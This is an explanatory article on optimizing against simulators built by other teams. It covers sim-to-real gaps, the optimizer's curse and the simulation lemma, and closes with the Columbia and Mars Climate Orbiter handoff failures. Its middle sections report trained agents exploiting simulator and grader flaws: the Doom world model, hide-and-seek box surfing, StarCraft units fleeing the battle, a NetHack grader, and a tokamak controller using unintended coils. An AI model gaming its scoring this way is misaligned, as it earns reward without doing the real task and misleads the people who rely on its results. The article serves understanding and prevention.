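# Optimizing against a model built by another team: lost assumptions, failures and handoff practices

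## Who builds the model, who optimizes against it, and what is handed over

Plasma physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne wrote a simulator of the tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Machine-learning researchers at DeepMind trained a controller in that simulator, and the two groups then ran the controller on the center's real tokamak. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the work.

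Many engineering projects now divide the work between two teams. A modelling team, usually of domain experts, builds and maintains a model of some part of the world. An optimizing team searches for a design that scores well in the model, or trains a system to do so. The supplied model is the one the modelling team gives to the optimizing team, and the handoff is the transfer of that model along with whatever its builders say or write about it.

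Every such model leaves things out. Its builders usually know some of the conditions under which it stops being accurate, but the team optimizing against it often does not. This raises the questions of how assumptions get lost between the two teams and which practices preserve them.

### Why the work is divided

The plainest reason to divide the work between teams is expertise. Federico Felici of the Swiss Plasma Center described the simulator as "based on more than 20 years of research", and the center already used it to test control configurations before applying them to the machine. Finding good settings still took lengthy calculations. DeepMind had algorithms for that kind of problem but no tokamak. According to EUROfusion's *EPFL and DeepMind use AI to control plasmas for nuclear fusion*, the collaboration goes back to a 2018 hackathon in London, where Felici explained his control problem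 to DeepMind's scientists.

Teams train in a model because it is cheaper, faster and safer than training on real robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), explains that learning on real robots is slow because the hardware is expensive, people have to attend to it and the work is hard to automate. A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and failed attempts don't break machines or hurt bystanders.

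A supplied model can itself consist of other supplied models, each with its own builders and assumptions. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a controller for a simulated plasma on the scale of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. They assembled most of their simulation from existing software. TORAX computes how heat moves through the core of the plasma, TokaMaker supplies the shape of the magnetic field, and Gym-TORAX connects the simulation to the learning algorithm.

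Companies now also build and sell reusable software environments in which AI developers train language-model agents. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people from both sides of this market in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. A vendor can sell one environment to several customers, and two founders put the price of an exclusive deal at four to five times that of a non-exclusive one. Vendors do not always learn how customers use their environments. One founder thought it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used the product for training by trial and error and how much for producing model solutions. A vendor who doesn't know how the product is used cannot check whether it suits that use.

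### Kinds of model

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a model as a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process, and counts the data that go into the model as part of it. A simulator is a model in the form of a program that imitates how the system behaves. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) calls a simulator's output a simulation trace, a record of the imitated behaviour over time. An optimizing team uses these traces as its training data.

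A digital twin is a model of one particular physical system, such as an aircraft engine, that is kept up to date with data from that system. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, contrast it with an ordinary base model, which does not change as the real system wears out and is repaired. Some definitions require more. The US National Academies, in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), require the twin to also inform decisions about its physical counterpart. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) is stricter and reserves the name for models that can control the physical system, calling a model that only receives data continuously a "digital shadow". The updating matters most at a handoff, because an optimizing team that copies a twin and cuts the data feed has an ordinary model, which was accurate when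 copied but no longer follows changes in the system.

Other simulators contain little or no hand-written physics. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recorded data to predict the next state of a system. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) covers its use in producing imagined experience from which a robot's controller can learn, and in judging candidate actions before the robot carries them out. But nobody wrote down where such a model applies. Jeen (2024) warns in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that learned simulators are only ever approximately right and can be "pathologically incorrect" outside the data they learned from.

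For AI agents that operate software, the model is often an imitation of other software. A training environment consists of the software an agent acts in during training and the tasks it is given. Barber and Denain give the example of an Excel clone in which the agent must create a pivot table from raw data. A grader, the part of the environment that scores an attempt, compares the agent's table with a reference solution. The clone is a model of the real spreadsheet program, and the grader is a model of a user's judgment.

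### Training in a model

Choi and colleagues trained their controller by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical score. The controller is a policy, a rule that chooses an action from what it observes, and here the rule is a neural network. Every half second it receives seven numbers. Three are the present settings of the plasma current, the heating beam and the plasma's elongation. The other four are the measured and target values of the plasma's stored energy and of its safety factor, a quantity related to stability. The controller then makes a small change to each of the three settings. The simulator computes how the plasma responds and returns a reward, which is 1 when the stored energy and safety factor are both exactly on target and shrinks towards 0 as either moves off target. If the simulation fails on a step, the reward for that step is −1.

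Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected total of these rewards,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. One run of a policy in a model over many steps is a rollout. In a learned simulator each prediction in a rollout becomes the input to the next, so an early error can travel through the rest of the run.

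The policy maximizes J in the model, while its owners care about J in the world. Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap belongs to a single policy, and is the difference between its scores in the two places:

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |.

Writers use "sim-to-real gap" for either the mismatch between a simulator and reality or the difference in a policy's performance between the two. The performance difference is the one that helps a team decide whether to deploy, and it does not simply follow from the mismatch. A crude simulator can produce a policy that works in reality if the policy is robust to the simulator's errors, while a much better simulator can produce one that fails because it earns its score from a small remaining error. Scoring well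 in a model by relying on something the model gets wrong is called model exploitation.

### What counts as an assumption

NASA defines an assumption as information that modellers assert as a basis for reasoning about a system. This covers much more than what a manual lists under "Assumptions".

Some assumptions limit the conditions under which a model is accurate. For one early experiment, the Lausanne team used an equation for the plasma current that they had designed for steady operation, and they later replaced it with one that better describes rapid changes. Anyone who received the older version without a note about this limit would have had a working program but no sign that it was less accurate for rapid changes. Units are also assumptions, since the number 150 in an input file may mean joules or megajoules, and the program may well run either way. The 2024 revision of NASA's standard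 requires modellers to record units and coordinate frames, which NASA had previously only recommended.

Models represent a time delay as a single number or leave it out. Degrave and colleagues modeled the tokamak's power supplies with one fixed delay, estimated from data. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most robot simulators assume that a motor delivers its torque instantly, although on a real robot the power electronics alone add a delay of hundreds of microseconds.

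Omitted events are harder to notice because there is no line of code to read. Robot simulators rarely include the battery. Its voltage drops under load, so the real motors have less torque available during hard acceleration, when the policy needs it. Simulators also tend to lack a real laboratory's protective mechanisms, such as virtual walls that restrict where the robot may go, and a policy trained without these walls may react badly to one. On the Lausanne tokamak, a power supply could get "stuck" and deliver no current for a while when the current in a coil changed direction. The simulated supplies had a bias, a delay and a random offset, none of which would make them stick.

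Assumptions about how people will behave are probably the weakest. Simulated people mostly follow predefined movements and have a few basic reactions. A delivery robot trained among simulated pedestrians who always step aside may learn to drive straight at them.

### Verification and validation

Engineers check models through verification and validation, two terms that are easy to confuse. Verification establishes whether the builders implemented the model they specified, with code that solves the intended equations accurately enough. Validation establishes how well the model represents the real world for its intended use.

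Mertens and Denil test their method on a gantry crane of the kind that ports use, which also illustrates the difference between verification and validation. If a programmer mistypes the equation for the swinging load, the model fails verification. If the code solves the equation correctly but the equation omits wind, the model passes verification. It may also pass validation for a crane inside a hall, where there is no wind, but may fail for one outdoors.

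Any claim that a model is valid therefore has to specify three things, which Mertens and Denil draw from a definition by the Society for Computer Simulation: a domain of applicability, a range of accuracy that the users consider good enough, and a purpose. Anyone who uses the model outside its domain or for another purpose has to validate it again.

NASA defines a model's domain of validation as the region enclosing all inputs for which the model's responses compare favourably with a referent, which can be the real system, a similar system, established theory or a more detailed model. The model's limits form a wider boundary, beyond which it does not function correctly. Between the two boundaries, the model still produces results, but nobody has found them to agree with a referent, and they look the same as any other results.

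If validity depends on a purpose, somebody has to know the purpose to judge it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome bioinformatics that separating the people who generate data from the people who use them can stop adequacy for purpose from working as a test. The argument concerns models of data, but the difficulty seems to carry over to simulators, because the modelling team doesn't know the use and the optimizing team doesn't know the model. NASA's remedy is to have the builders record the model's permissible uses and the users compare their proposed use with that record. This helps only as far as both descriptions are specific, since "controller design" could mean checking one controller or searching through a million.

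### What crosses the boundary

Code is the most obvious thing to hand over. It shows exactly what the model computes, but rarely what its builders chose to leave out or why. The parameters come with it as numbers with no stated source. A friction coefficient may have come from a measurement, a handbook, or calibration, in which modellers adjust a value until the output better matches some set of data. A calibrated value may be compensating for an error elsewhere in the model, in which case there is little reason to trust it under new conditions.

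The data behind a model help show where its predictions are supported. For a learned simulator, they may be the best guide available, but a modelling team may withhold them because they are confidential or very large. Documents can provide much of the other information that the recipients need. For example, Choi and colleagues state in their paper that they do not separately model the physical dynamics of the actuators or the lower-level controllers that would sit between the policy and a real machine. A handoff record collects such statements, in writing or in machine-readable form, so that whoever receives the model also receives its assumptions, limits and permitted uses.

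Builders also have unwritten knowledge of where the model fails, which they tend to pass on only in conversation. Degrave and colleagues mention "known regions" in which their simulator represents the plasma's dynamics poorly. In Lausanne this knowledge was easy to share, because physicists and machine-learning researchers worked on the project and wrote the paper together. A team that downloads a simulator, or buys one from a vendor with many customers, may have nobody to ask.

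### Predicting, comparing and searching

The tokamak simulator can be used in three different ways. A physicist can use it to predict the plasma's shape under a given series of coil voltages. The center's staff also used it to compare control configurations before putting one on the machine. DeepMind's algorithm used it to search for a control policy, running 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, generally for one to three days, and repeatedly adjusting the policy in whatever direction raised the reward. The study by Choi and colleagues was smaller, but its limit of 4,000 runs of 400 steps still allowed 1.6 million control decisions.

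When people use a model to predict or to compare a few options, they choose the inputs themselves. Someone who has worked with the machine will mostly choose familiar inputs, and can check each answer and reject any that make no physical sense. In a search, the algorithm chooses the inputs, and no one checks each answer when there are 1.6 million of them.

A model that is adequate for predicting and for comparing a few options can be inadequate for searching millions, even if its code hasn't changed. Teams easily miss this because the model's good reputation comes from the easier uses. Mertens and Denil's rule is that a new purpose calls for a new validation effort, and going from comparing ten designs to searching ten million is a change of purpose.

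## Why an optimizer finds a model's errors

Suppose a team has to choose the running speed of a cooling fan. The example is invented, and small enough to check by hand. Engineers measured how much heat the fan removes at speeds s between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum, and a straight line fits their measurements: Q = 100s kilowatts. The fan's power use is 20s³ kilowatts at any speed. An optimizing team receives the two formulas and looks for the speed, anywhere from 0 to 1, that maximizes heat removal minus power use:

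J_sim(s) = 100s − 20s³.

This score rises all the way to full speed, where the model predicts 80, so the search chooses full speed. In reality, heat removal levels off at 80 kW once the speed reaches 0.8. At full speed the fan still removes 80 kW but draws 20 kW, for a true score of 60. The best speed is s = 0.8, the fastest the engineers had tested, where the fan removes the same 80 kW but draws about 10.2 kW, for a true score of 69.8.

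Nobody made a mistake in fitting the line, which is exact over the measured range. Over all speeds from 0 to 1 its error averages only 2 kW. At the speed the search picked, the error is 20 kW, the largest anywhere, and this is no coincidence. A model's score is the true score plus an error,

J_sim = J_real + e,

and a search for a higher J_sim can succeed by raising either term. Between s = 0.8 and s = 1.0 the true score falls by 9.8 while the error grows by 20, so the predicted score goes up by 10.2.

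A large error at the chosen point can come from selection among many candidates, a shift to conditions that nobody validated, or the accumulation of small errors over many steps. The fan example involves only a shift in conditions. The three causes often occur together, but distinguishing them helps because they call for different checks.

### Selection among many candidates

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the model's estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average for each option. This is easiest to see when the options are equally good. Their estimates then differ only because of their errors, so the highest estimate belongs to the option with the largest error in its favour.

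When the options differ in value, the chosen option's estimate still exceeds its true value on average, unless the errors never affect the choice. The best option's estimate is right on average, and the highest estimate is never below it, so the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the best option's true value. The chosen option cannot be worth more than that.

The overstatement tends to grow with the number of options. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected overstatement is the expected value of the largest error. It grows slowly, from about 1.5 for 10 options to 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. For a million similar policies it is probably less than 4.9, because similar policies share most of their errors. But a normal distribution may understate how often large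 errors occur. If a simulator's errors are small nearly everywhere and huge in a few places, a larger search is more likely to include one of those places.

The overstatement shrinks when the options differ in true value. For three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. At that widest spacing, the option that looks best is truly the best 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own paper, which had originally reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation.

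Rerunning the winning design on a supplied model does not necessarily help. Fresh rollouts will expose an error that comes from chance variation between rollouts, but a deterministic simulator makes the same error about the same design every time. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves it further where the estimate is less reliable. To do this, a team needs to know how large the model's errors are, and the people who built the model are usually best placed to say.

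### Shift to conditions nobody validated

Selection would inflate the winner's score even if a model were equally reliable everywhere, and few models are. A validation report gives an error averaged over some set of situations, and a policy may spend its time in quite different ones. If a model is right in 99% of the situations in its validation data and badly wrong in the other 1%, then for a policy that spends half its time in that 1%, the model is badly wrong half the time.

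*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) makes the same point about learned simulators. Developers usually train these to minimize average prediction error over recorded data, but the error that matters is the error along the paths the policy takes. A simulator with excellent average accuracy can fail on one transition that the policy then visits repeatedly.

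The policy departs from the data partly because the optimizing team wants it to outperform the existing controller. According to Jeen, data from real systems tend to be small and uniform because they come from whatever controller was already in use, which was run to do its job rather than to explore. A policy that does much better probably has to act differently, and the model's predictions about those actions have the least support in the data.

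*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent's controller entirely inside a learned simulator of the video game Doom. The simulated monsters were supposed to shoot fireballs at the player. In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept them from shooting at all in some rollouts, and when a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements could make it vanish. No such trick exists in the real game.

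According to Ha and Schmidhuber, such a policy usually fails in the real game partly because it visits states far from the simulator's training data. In their design, the controller could also read the simulator's hidden internal state, whereas a player sees only the screen, and they said this made it easier to find actions that manipulated the simulator. An optimizing team may create the same problem if it feeds a supplied model's internal variables to its policy simply because the software makes them available.

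### Accumulation over many steps

Choosing the fan speed took a single prediction, but a policy that acts over many steps depends on a long series of predictions, and small errors in them can add up. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, is the standard bound on how far a policy's score in a model can be from its score in reality, given how wrong the model can be in one step.

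Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two environments that share the same states and actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ. Assume that the rewards are also identical. Let δ be the model's largest one-step error in total variation, which is the share of probability one would have to move to turn the model's distribution over next states into the real one. Then for every policy π,

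|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)².

(Lobel and Parr write the lemma in terms of the summed absolute differences in probability, which equal 2δ.)

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible score is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability in each step, δ is 0.01 and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. Even though the model is 99% right at every step, the bound allows errors of up to 99 points on a scale of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. The bound is this large because 1 − γ is squared in the formula's denominator. There are effectively about a hundred steps in which an error can occur, and each error can affect up to about a hundred steps of later reward. With γ = 0.9, only about ten steps count, and the same 1% error gives a bound of 0.9 on a scale of 10.

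The figure of 99 is pessimistic even as a worst case. As Lobel and Parr explain, the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of probability at every step, without end, so that after enough steps it has misplaced more than all of it. They keep track instead of how much the two distributions still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so at least 0.99ᵗ of it remains after t steps. This leads to an exact worst case,

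1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)),

which for the same numbers comes to about 50.

A simple example reaches this limit. A machine earns a reward of 1 in every step for as long as it runs. In the model it runs forever, but in reality it has a 1% chance of breaking down in each step, after which it earns nothing. The model predicts a score of 100 and the true score is about 50, although no single prediction was off by more than 1%. (Lobel and Parr put the breakdowns in the model instead, but the bound is the same in both directions.) Omitting a possible failure, such as the power supplies getting stuck on the Lausanne tokamak, is an error of this general kind.

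The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but a team that optimizes in a model wants to know how much worse its chosen policy will do in reality than the best policy available. Lobel and Parr show that the limit on this loss is twice the lemma's limit, because the model may score the truly best policy too low and the chosen one too high, and the two errors add up. For the fan, the model was right about s = 0.8 and overrated s = 1.0 by 20 points, so the loss could not exceed 20, and it was in fact 9.8. In the example with γ = 0.99, doubling even the exact bound gives a limit of 99.5 out of 100.

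These are all worst cases, and a typical model should do far better. Its errors may partly cancel, and many will occur where little reward is at stake. Total variation is also a strict measure for physical simulators. If a deterministic model places a robot's hand one millimetre from where it really ends up, the total variation is 100%, because the predicted and actual states differ. Dann and colleagues note that other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, account for how far apart two states are and often suit continuous systems better.

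The worst case still matters for a policy found by searching in the model. Such a policy was selected partly because of the model's errors, so it is more likely to depend on the damaging ones. There is no particular reason to expect the worst case for a policy that somebody wrote without looking at the model.

### One wrong entry

Even a simulator that is wrong about only one combination of state and action can be useless to a learner who doesn't know which one. Jiang (2018) proved in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* that, in the worst case, the number of trials such a learner needs in the real environment still grows with the total number of states, as it would without any simulator.

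Jiang illustrates this with a grid in which an agent must get past a barrier to reach a reward. The barrier has one gate, and running into an obstacle ends the attempt. The simulator is correct except that its gate is closed. Every policy therefore scores zero in the simulator, and the learner has no reason to prefer one to another. It has to try the obstacles one by one in the real environment, which could take a thousand attempts if the barrier has a thousand sections.

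The closed-gate error is pessimistic, so it steers the search away from the one place where a real test would reveal it, and it can remain in the model indefinitely. The fan model, by contrast, was too optimistic about full speed. That error led the search to full speed, where a single test on the real fan would have exposed it. A modelling team that adds a safety margin to its model may introduce pessimistic errors on purpose, without the optimizing team ever learning what the margin ruled out.

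An optimistic error alone does not make a simulator useful, however. Jiang also considers a simulator with a gate in the wrong place. The agent tries that gate, hits an obstacle, corrects the entry and is back to a simulator with no gate. To avoid this, Jiang requires the best score in the simulator to stay at least as high as the best real score, no matter which of its errors are corrected. The number of real trials then depends on the number of errors and the length of an attempt, and no longer on the size of the environment.

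Even then, the order of work matters. Jiang's algorithms find the best policy in the simulator, try it in reality, revise the simulator and repeat. If a team cannot edit the simulator, one version instead ends a simulated attempt whenever it reaches an entry that real data have shown to be wrong. Jiang proved that no algorithm can achieve the same efficiency if a team collects all its real data before consulting the simulator, because the team cannot know in advance where a policy found in the simulator will go. The theory assumes that few entries are wrong, which Jiang concedes can be unrealistic, and it doesn't fit well with a physics simulator that is slightly wrong everywhere. But the finding about order suggests a problem with handoffs in which the modelling team validates the model, delivers it and moves on to other work.

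### Accuracy and usefulness

Researchers use the term objective mismatch for cases in which the model with the lower prediction error leads to the worse policy. Suppose, for example, that a second model of the fan predicts heat removal 5% too low at every speed but levels off at 0.8, as the real fan does. In the measured range, the second model is off by 2 to 4 kW, while the straight line is exact. Averaged over all speeds from 0 to 1, the second model's error is 2.4 kW and the straight line's is 2 kW. Yet a search using the second model picks s = 0.8, the best speed, while a search using the straight line picks s = 1.0.

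Conversely, a model can have a large prediction error that does no harm. Dann and colleagues imagine an environment with a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene very badly by any measure that counts the whole picture, but it is a perfect simulator for a policy whose rewards have nothing to do with the television.

Dann and colleagues therefore distinguish several standards of fidelity. The strictest requires a simulator to reproduce whole sequences of events. They associate this standard with the ideal of a digital twin and consider it infeasible for large systems. A weaker standard requires the simulator to score every policy of interest correctly. The weakest requires only that the best achievable score be right, which is not enough because a simulator can meet it and still recommend the wrong policy. They favour scoring every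 policy correctly, and propose training the simulator against an adversarial policy that looks for the largest gap between simulated and real scores.

That standard is hard to check because it requires real scores for policies that nobody has run yet. Prediction error on recorded data is much easier to measure, which is probably why most teams report it. An optimizing team can still ask for the error in the region where it expects its policies to operate, though it often won't know that region until it has trained a policy.

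### Exploited physics engines

Engineers write a conventional physics engine by hand, so there is no training data for an optimizer to stray from. But they still expect the engine to be used under certain conditions and never try it under others. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), who trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The simulation ran on MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine that another group had developed.

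The first version of the space had no boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the space and penalized agents that left it. Later the hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, which was still roughly the game the researchers had in mind.

Then the seekers began to surf, climbing onto a box and riding it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulation let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was standing on the ground. A person on a real box has nothing to push against except the box. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Both tricks depended on situations that a designer would hardly think to test. The simulation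 may have been adequate for agents that walk on a floor and push things around in the open.

Fixing one exploit does not show that a simulation is sound, as the series of tricks in hide-and-seek suggests. The simulation may also contain errors that earlier algorithms did not find. Dharna and colleagues report that their agent exploited a flawed grader in the game NetHack, which previous methods had not done. They suspected that this was because their agent explored better. If they were right, a supplied model that has worked well for one team may fail when another team uses a stronger optimizer.

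These cases are good evidence that agents exploit errors in both hand-written and learned simulators, but they are little help in estimating how often. Dharna and colleagues collected them because they were surprising, and researchers rarely write up training runs in which an agent failed to find a bug. Exploitation is also easier to diagnose in games, since anyone watching can see that something is wrong when an agent rides on a box.

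### Bumps on an airfoil

An optimizer can exploit a model's errors even when the same team handles both the model and the optimization, and even when no machine learning is involved. In the 1990s, Mark Drela of MIT used numerical optimization to try to improve the cross-section of a wing. He had designed the original airfoil for the Daedalus human-powered aircraft, had developed the flow solver's method with a colleague, and had written about the optimization program as its developer.

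In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) first minimized drag at a single lift coefficient, a measure of lift relative to airspeed, air density and wing area that varies in flight. With no other conditions, the airfoil became too thin to build. Drela needed several attempts to find a suitable set of constraints on thickness, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the tendency to pitch. The program then found a shape with 13% less drag, but it was better than the old airfoil only in a narrow range around the chosen lift coefficient, and worse outside it. The range became narrower as the program was given more freedom to vary the shape.

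The cause was a small bump that the program had added to the wing. On a wing of this kind, the air separates from the surface for a short stretch and then reattaches, which adds drag. The bump filled the gap under the separated air. The gap moves when the lift coefficient changes, so the bump no longer fills it. At lower lift the air separated from the bump itself and left a larger gap than before, and at higher lift the bump caused friction drag and an early stall.

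Drela next asked for low drag at two lift coefficients and got an airfoil with two bumps; asking for six gave six bumps. The drag penalty between the chosen points shrank each time but did not disappear. Drela concluded that the number of operating conditions in the test must grow roughly in proportion to the number of design parameters, because each added parameter lets the program shape the surface at a finer scale. A test thorough enough for a search over five parameters may therefore be far too sparse for a search over ninety.

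A second study optimized an airfoil for much faster flight. The program cut drag by 37% at the Mach number in the test, but drag at lower speeds rose considerably. An earlier attempt at the same problem had fixed the wing's thickness at one point along its width to leave room for the structure inside. The program kept the thickness at that point and thinned the wing around it.

According to Drela, the program correctly solved the problem it was given, and the fault lay in how that problem represented the aircraft's needs, not in the flow solver. In the notation of the fan example, J_sim would differ from J_real even if the solver's physics were accurate at every tested point, because the score represented a flight at a constant lift coefficient. A team therefore also has to examine the operating conditions, the constraints and the score, which are parts of a supplied model too. A search can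 exploit what they leave out just as it exploits an error in the physics.

Drela also wrote that none of this was obvious at the outset, even to someone with long experience of the subject. That experience helped only after the bumps appeared, when Drela could recognize them and work out their cause from the airflow.

### What a handoff adds

With two teams, the person who sees the bump may not know that it is odd. The engineers who measured the cooling fan know that their data stop at a speed of 0.8, so they would be suspicious of a recommendation to run at full speed. But they have delivered their formula and may never see the recommendation. The optimizing team sees a speed within the permitted range and a predicted score of 80, and the formula Q = 100s doesn't show that the data stop at 0.8.

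The training curve doesn't reveal exploitation either, because exploitation makes it go up. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early attempts to train agents for small battles in the game StarCraft II. Rewards were rising, and the researchers took this for progress. When they watched the agents, they found that the units were running out of the area in which the learning system controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought the battles rather well. The researchers recognized the problem as soon as they looked, because anyone can see that soldiers are leaving a battlefield. A machine-learning team would need specialist knowledge to spot a similar problem in coil currents or a temperature profile.

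Something similar happened on the Lausanne tokamak, in a collaboration that had experts on both sides. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalled in an interview that an early controller kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for a different purpose. This surprised the physicists and put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The cause was a missing constraint rather than an error in the simulated physics. The machine's engineers took for granted that those coils would not be used that way. A team without those physicists would have seen two seconds of stable plasma as a complete success. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, and the researchers removed the controller's access to the coils and retrained it.

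## How assumptions get lost between teams: accidents and field studies

The Lausanne project could correct its controller because the physicists were there to see what it did. In three spaceflight accidents, according to the official inquiries, someone had the relevant knowledge, but it either did not reach the people who needed it or reached them and made no difference. Inquiry boards can read the code, e-mails and test records and question the people involved, so their reports often establish what one group assumed, who knew it was wrong, and where anyone had written it down.

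In each of the three accidents, one group relied on a model, program or data file that another group had produced, though none of the accidents involved an optimizer.

### Columbia and the Crater model

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day. Over the weekend, analysts at the contractor Boeing estimated the foam's size and speed, then used a model called Crater to predict how far it would have penetrated the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs what they did and what they knew about the model.

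Crater began in 1966 as an equation for the damage done by micrometeoroids, and engineers adapted it to the shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985. It gives the depth of penetration as

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6)),

where L, d and ρ_P are the projectile's length, diameter and density, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's compressive strength and density. The equation returns an answer for a projectile of any size. If the shape, speed and materials stay the same, doubling the diameter doubles the predicted depth, whether or not anyone has ever tested a projectile that large.

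In the tests behind Crater, engineers used pieces of ice and foam no larger than about 3 cubic inches, and tested them against single tiles, never against groups of tiles as they sit on the shuttle. They tested nothing larger because nobody believed larger debris could hit the shuttle. Analysts normally used Crater on launch day to assess small debris, mostly ice from the fuel tank. The larger of the two size estimates they entered for Columbia was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The board's own best estimate was 400 times the volume of that piece.

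Someone who checked the inputs one at a time would have seen the 400-fold excess in volume only as a threefold excess in diameter. The board lists four inputs that had an applicable range, and the foam was within range on three: its density, its speed and the ratio of its length to its diameter. Its diameter was 6 inches, against a maximum of 2. The length had no limit of its own because the equation uses it only in the ratio.

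The engineer who ran Crater held Boeing's certificate for it and had received formal training from senior colleagues in Houston, but had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Boeing's more experienced analysts, in Huntington Beach, California, had performed or overseen all such analyses until then, but the Houston engineer did not consult them. Boeing finished moving the responsibility to Houston that same month, and Columbia's mission was the first without the California engineers' direct involvement.

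Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result for two reasons. First, the equation ignores a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, although nobody had tested how much that layer would help against so large a piece. Second, Crater had a reputation for being "conservative", meaning that it predicted more damage than actually occurred. Tests had shown this for small projectiles, but the board wrote that the model's precision is unknown outside its validated limits, so there was no basis for assuming that it still overestimated damage.

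The foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, a material that Crater does not cover. For that area, the analysts used a similar algorithm meant to help designers choose the thickness of the panels. Engineers had checked it in 1984 with ice cylinders less than 4 inches long. It predicted that debris would go through a panel at any angle above 15 degrees, and one of the possible impacts under study was a strike on the front edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not go through even at 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

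Both models had therefore predicted serious damage, but the engineers set each prediction aside because of what they believed about the model. On February 1, hot air entered the wing through a hole in a front-edge panel, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

A better handoff of Crater might not have saved the Columbia crew. Shuttle managers had said they believed the strike was harmless before any analysis began, and they declined to request the pictures of the wing in orbit that engineers wanted. Warnings about the model's limits were lost between California and Houston, and again between the engineers and the managers, who never received a full account of the analysis's assumptions and uncertainty.

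### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was a $125 million spacecraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built and operated it, and navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California worked out its path. Spinning flywheels controlled the craft's orientation. When they built up too much momentum, the craft fired small thrusters to slow them down, which also pushed it slightly off its path. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

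The specification for that file required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software, which took the values as newton-seconds, underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board's *Phase I Report* (1999) names the failure to use metric units as the root cause of the loss. The computer on board the spacecraft did the same calculation correctly in metric units.

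The specification for this file stated the assumption, but the programmers did not follow the specification, and the navigators took for granted that they had. According to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), the project's verification did not confirm that the software met its requirements. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end, which would have meant following a known thruster firing through the file and into the navigators' calculation.

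The project team had nine months of flight to notice the error. For the first four, the file had formatting errors and the navigators could not use it, so they modelled the firings themselves from e-mailed notices of when each occurred. They began using the corrected file in April 1999, and within a week they could see that something was underestimating the firings. The error was hard to identify because the navigators measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows motion towards or away from the Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways to that line.

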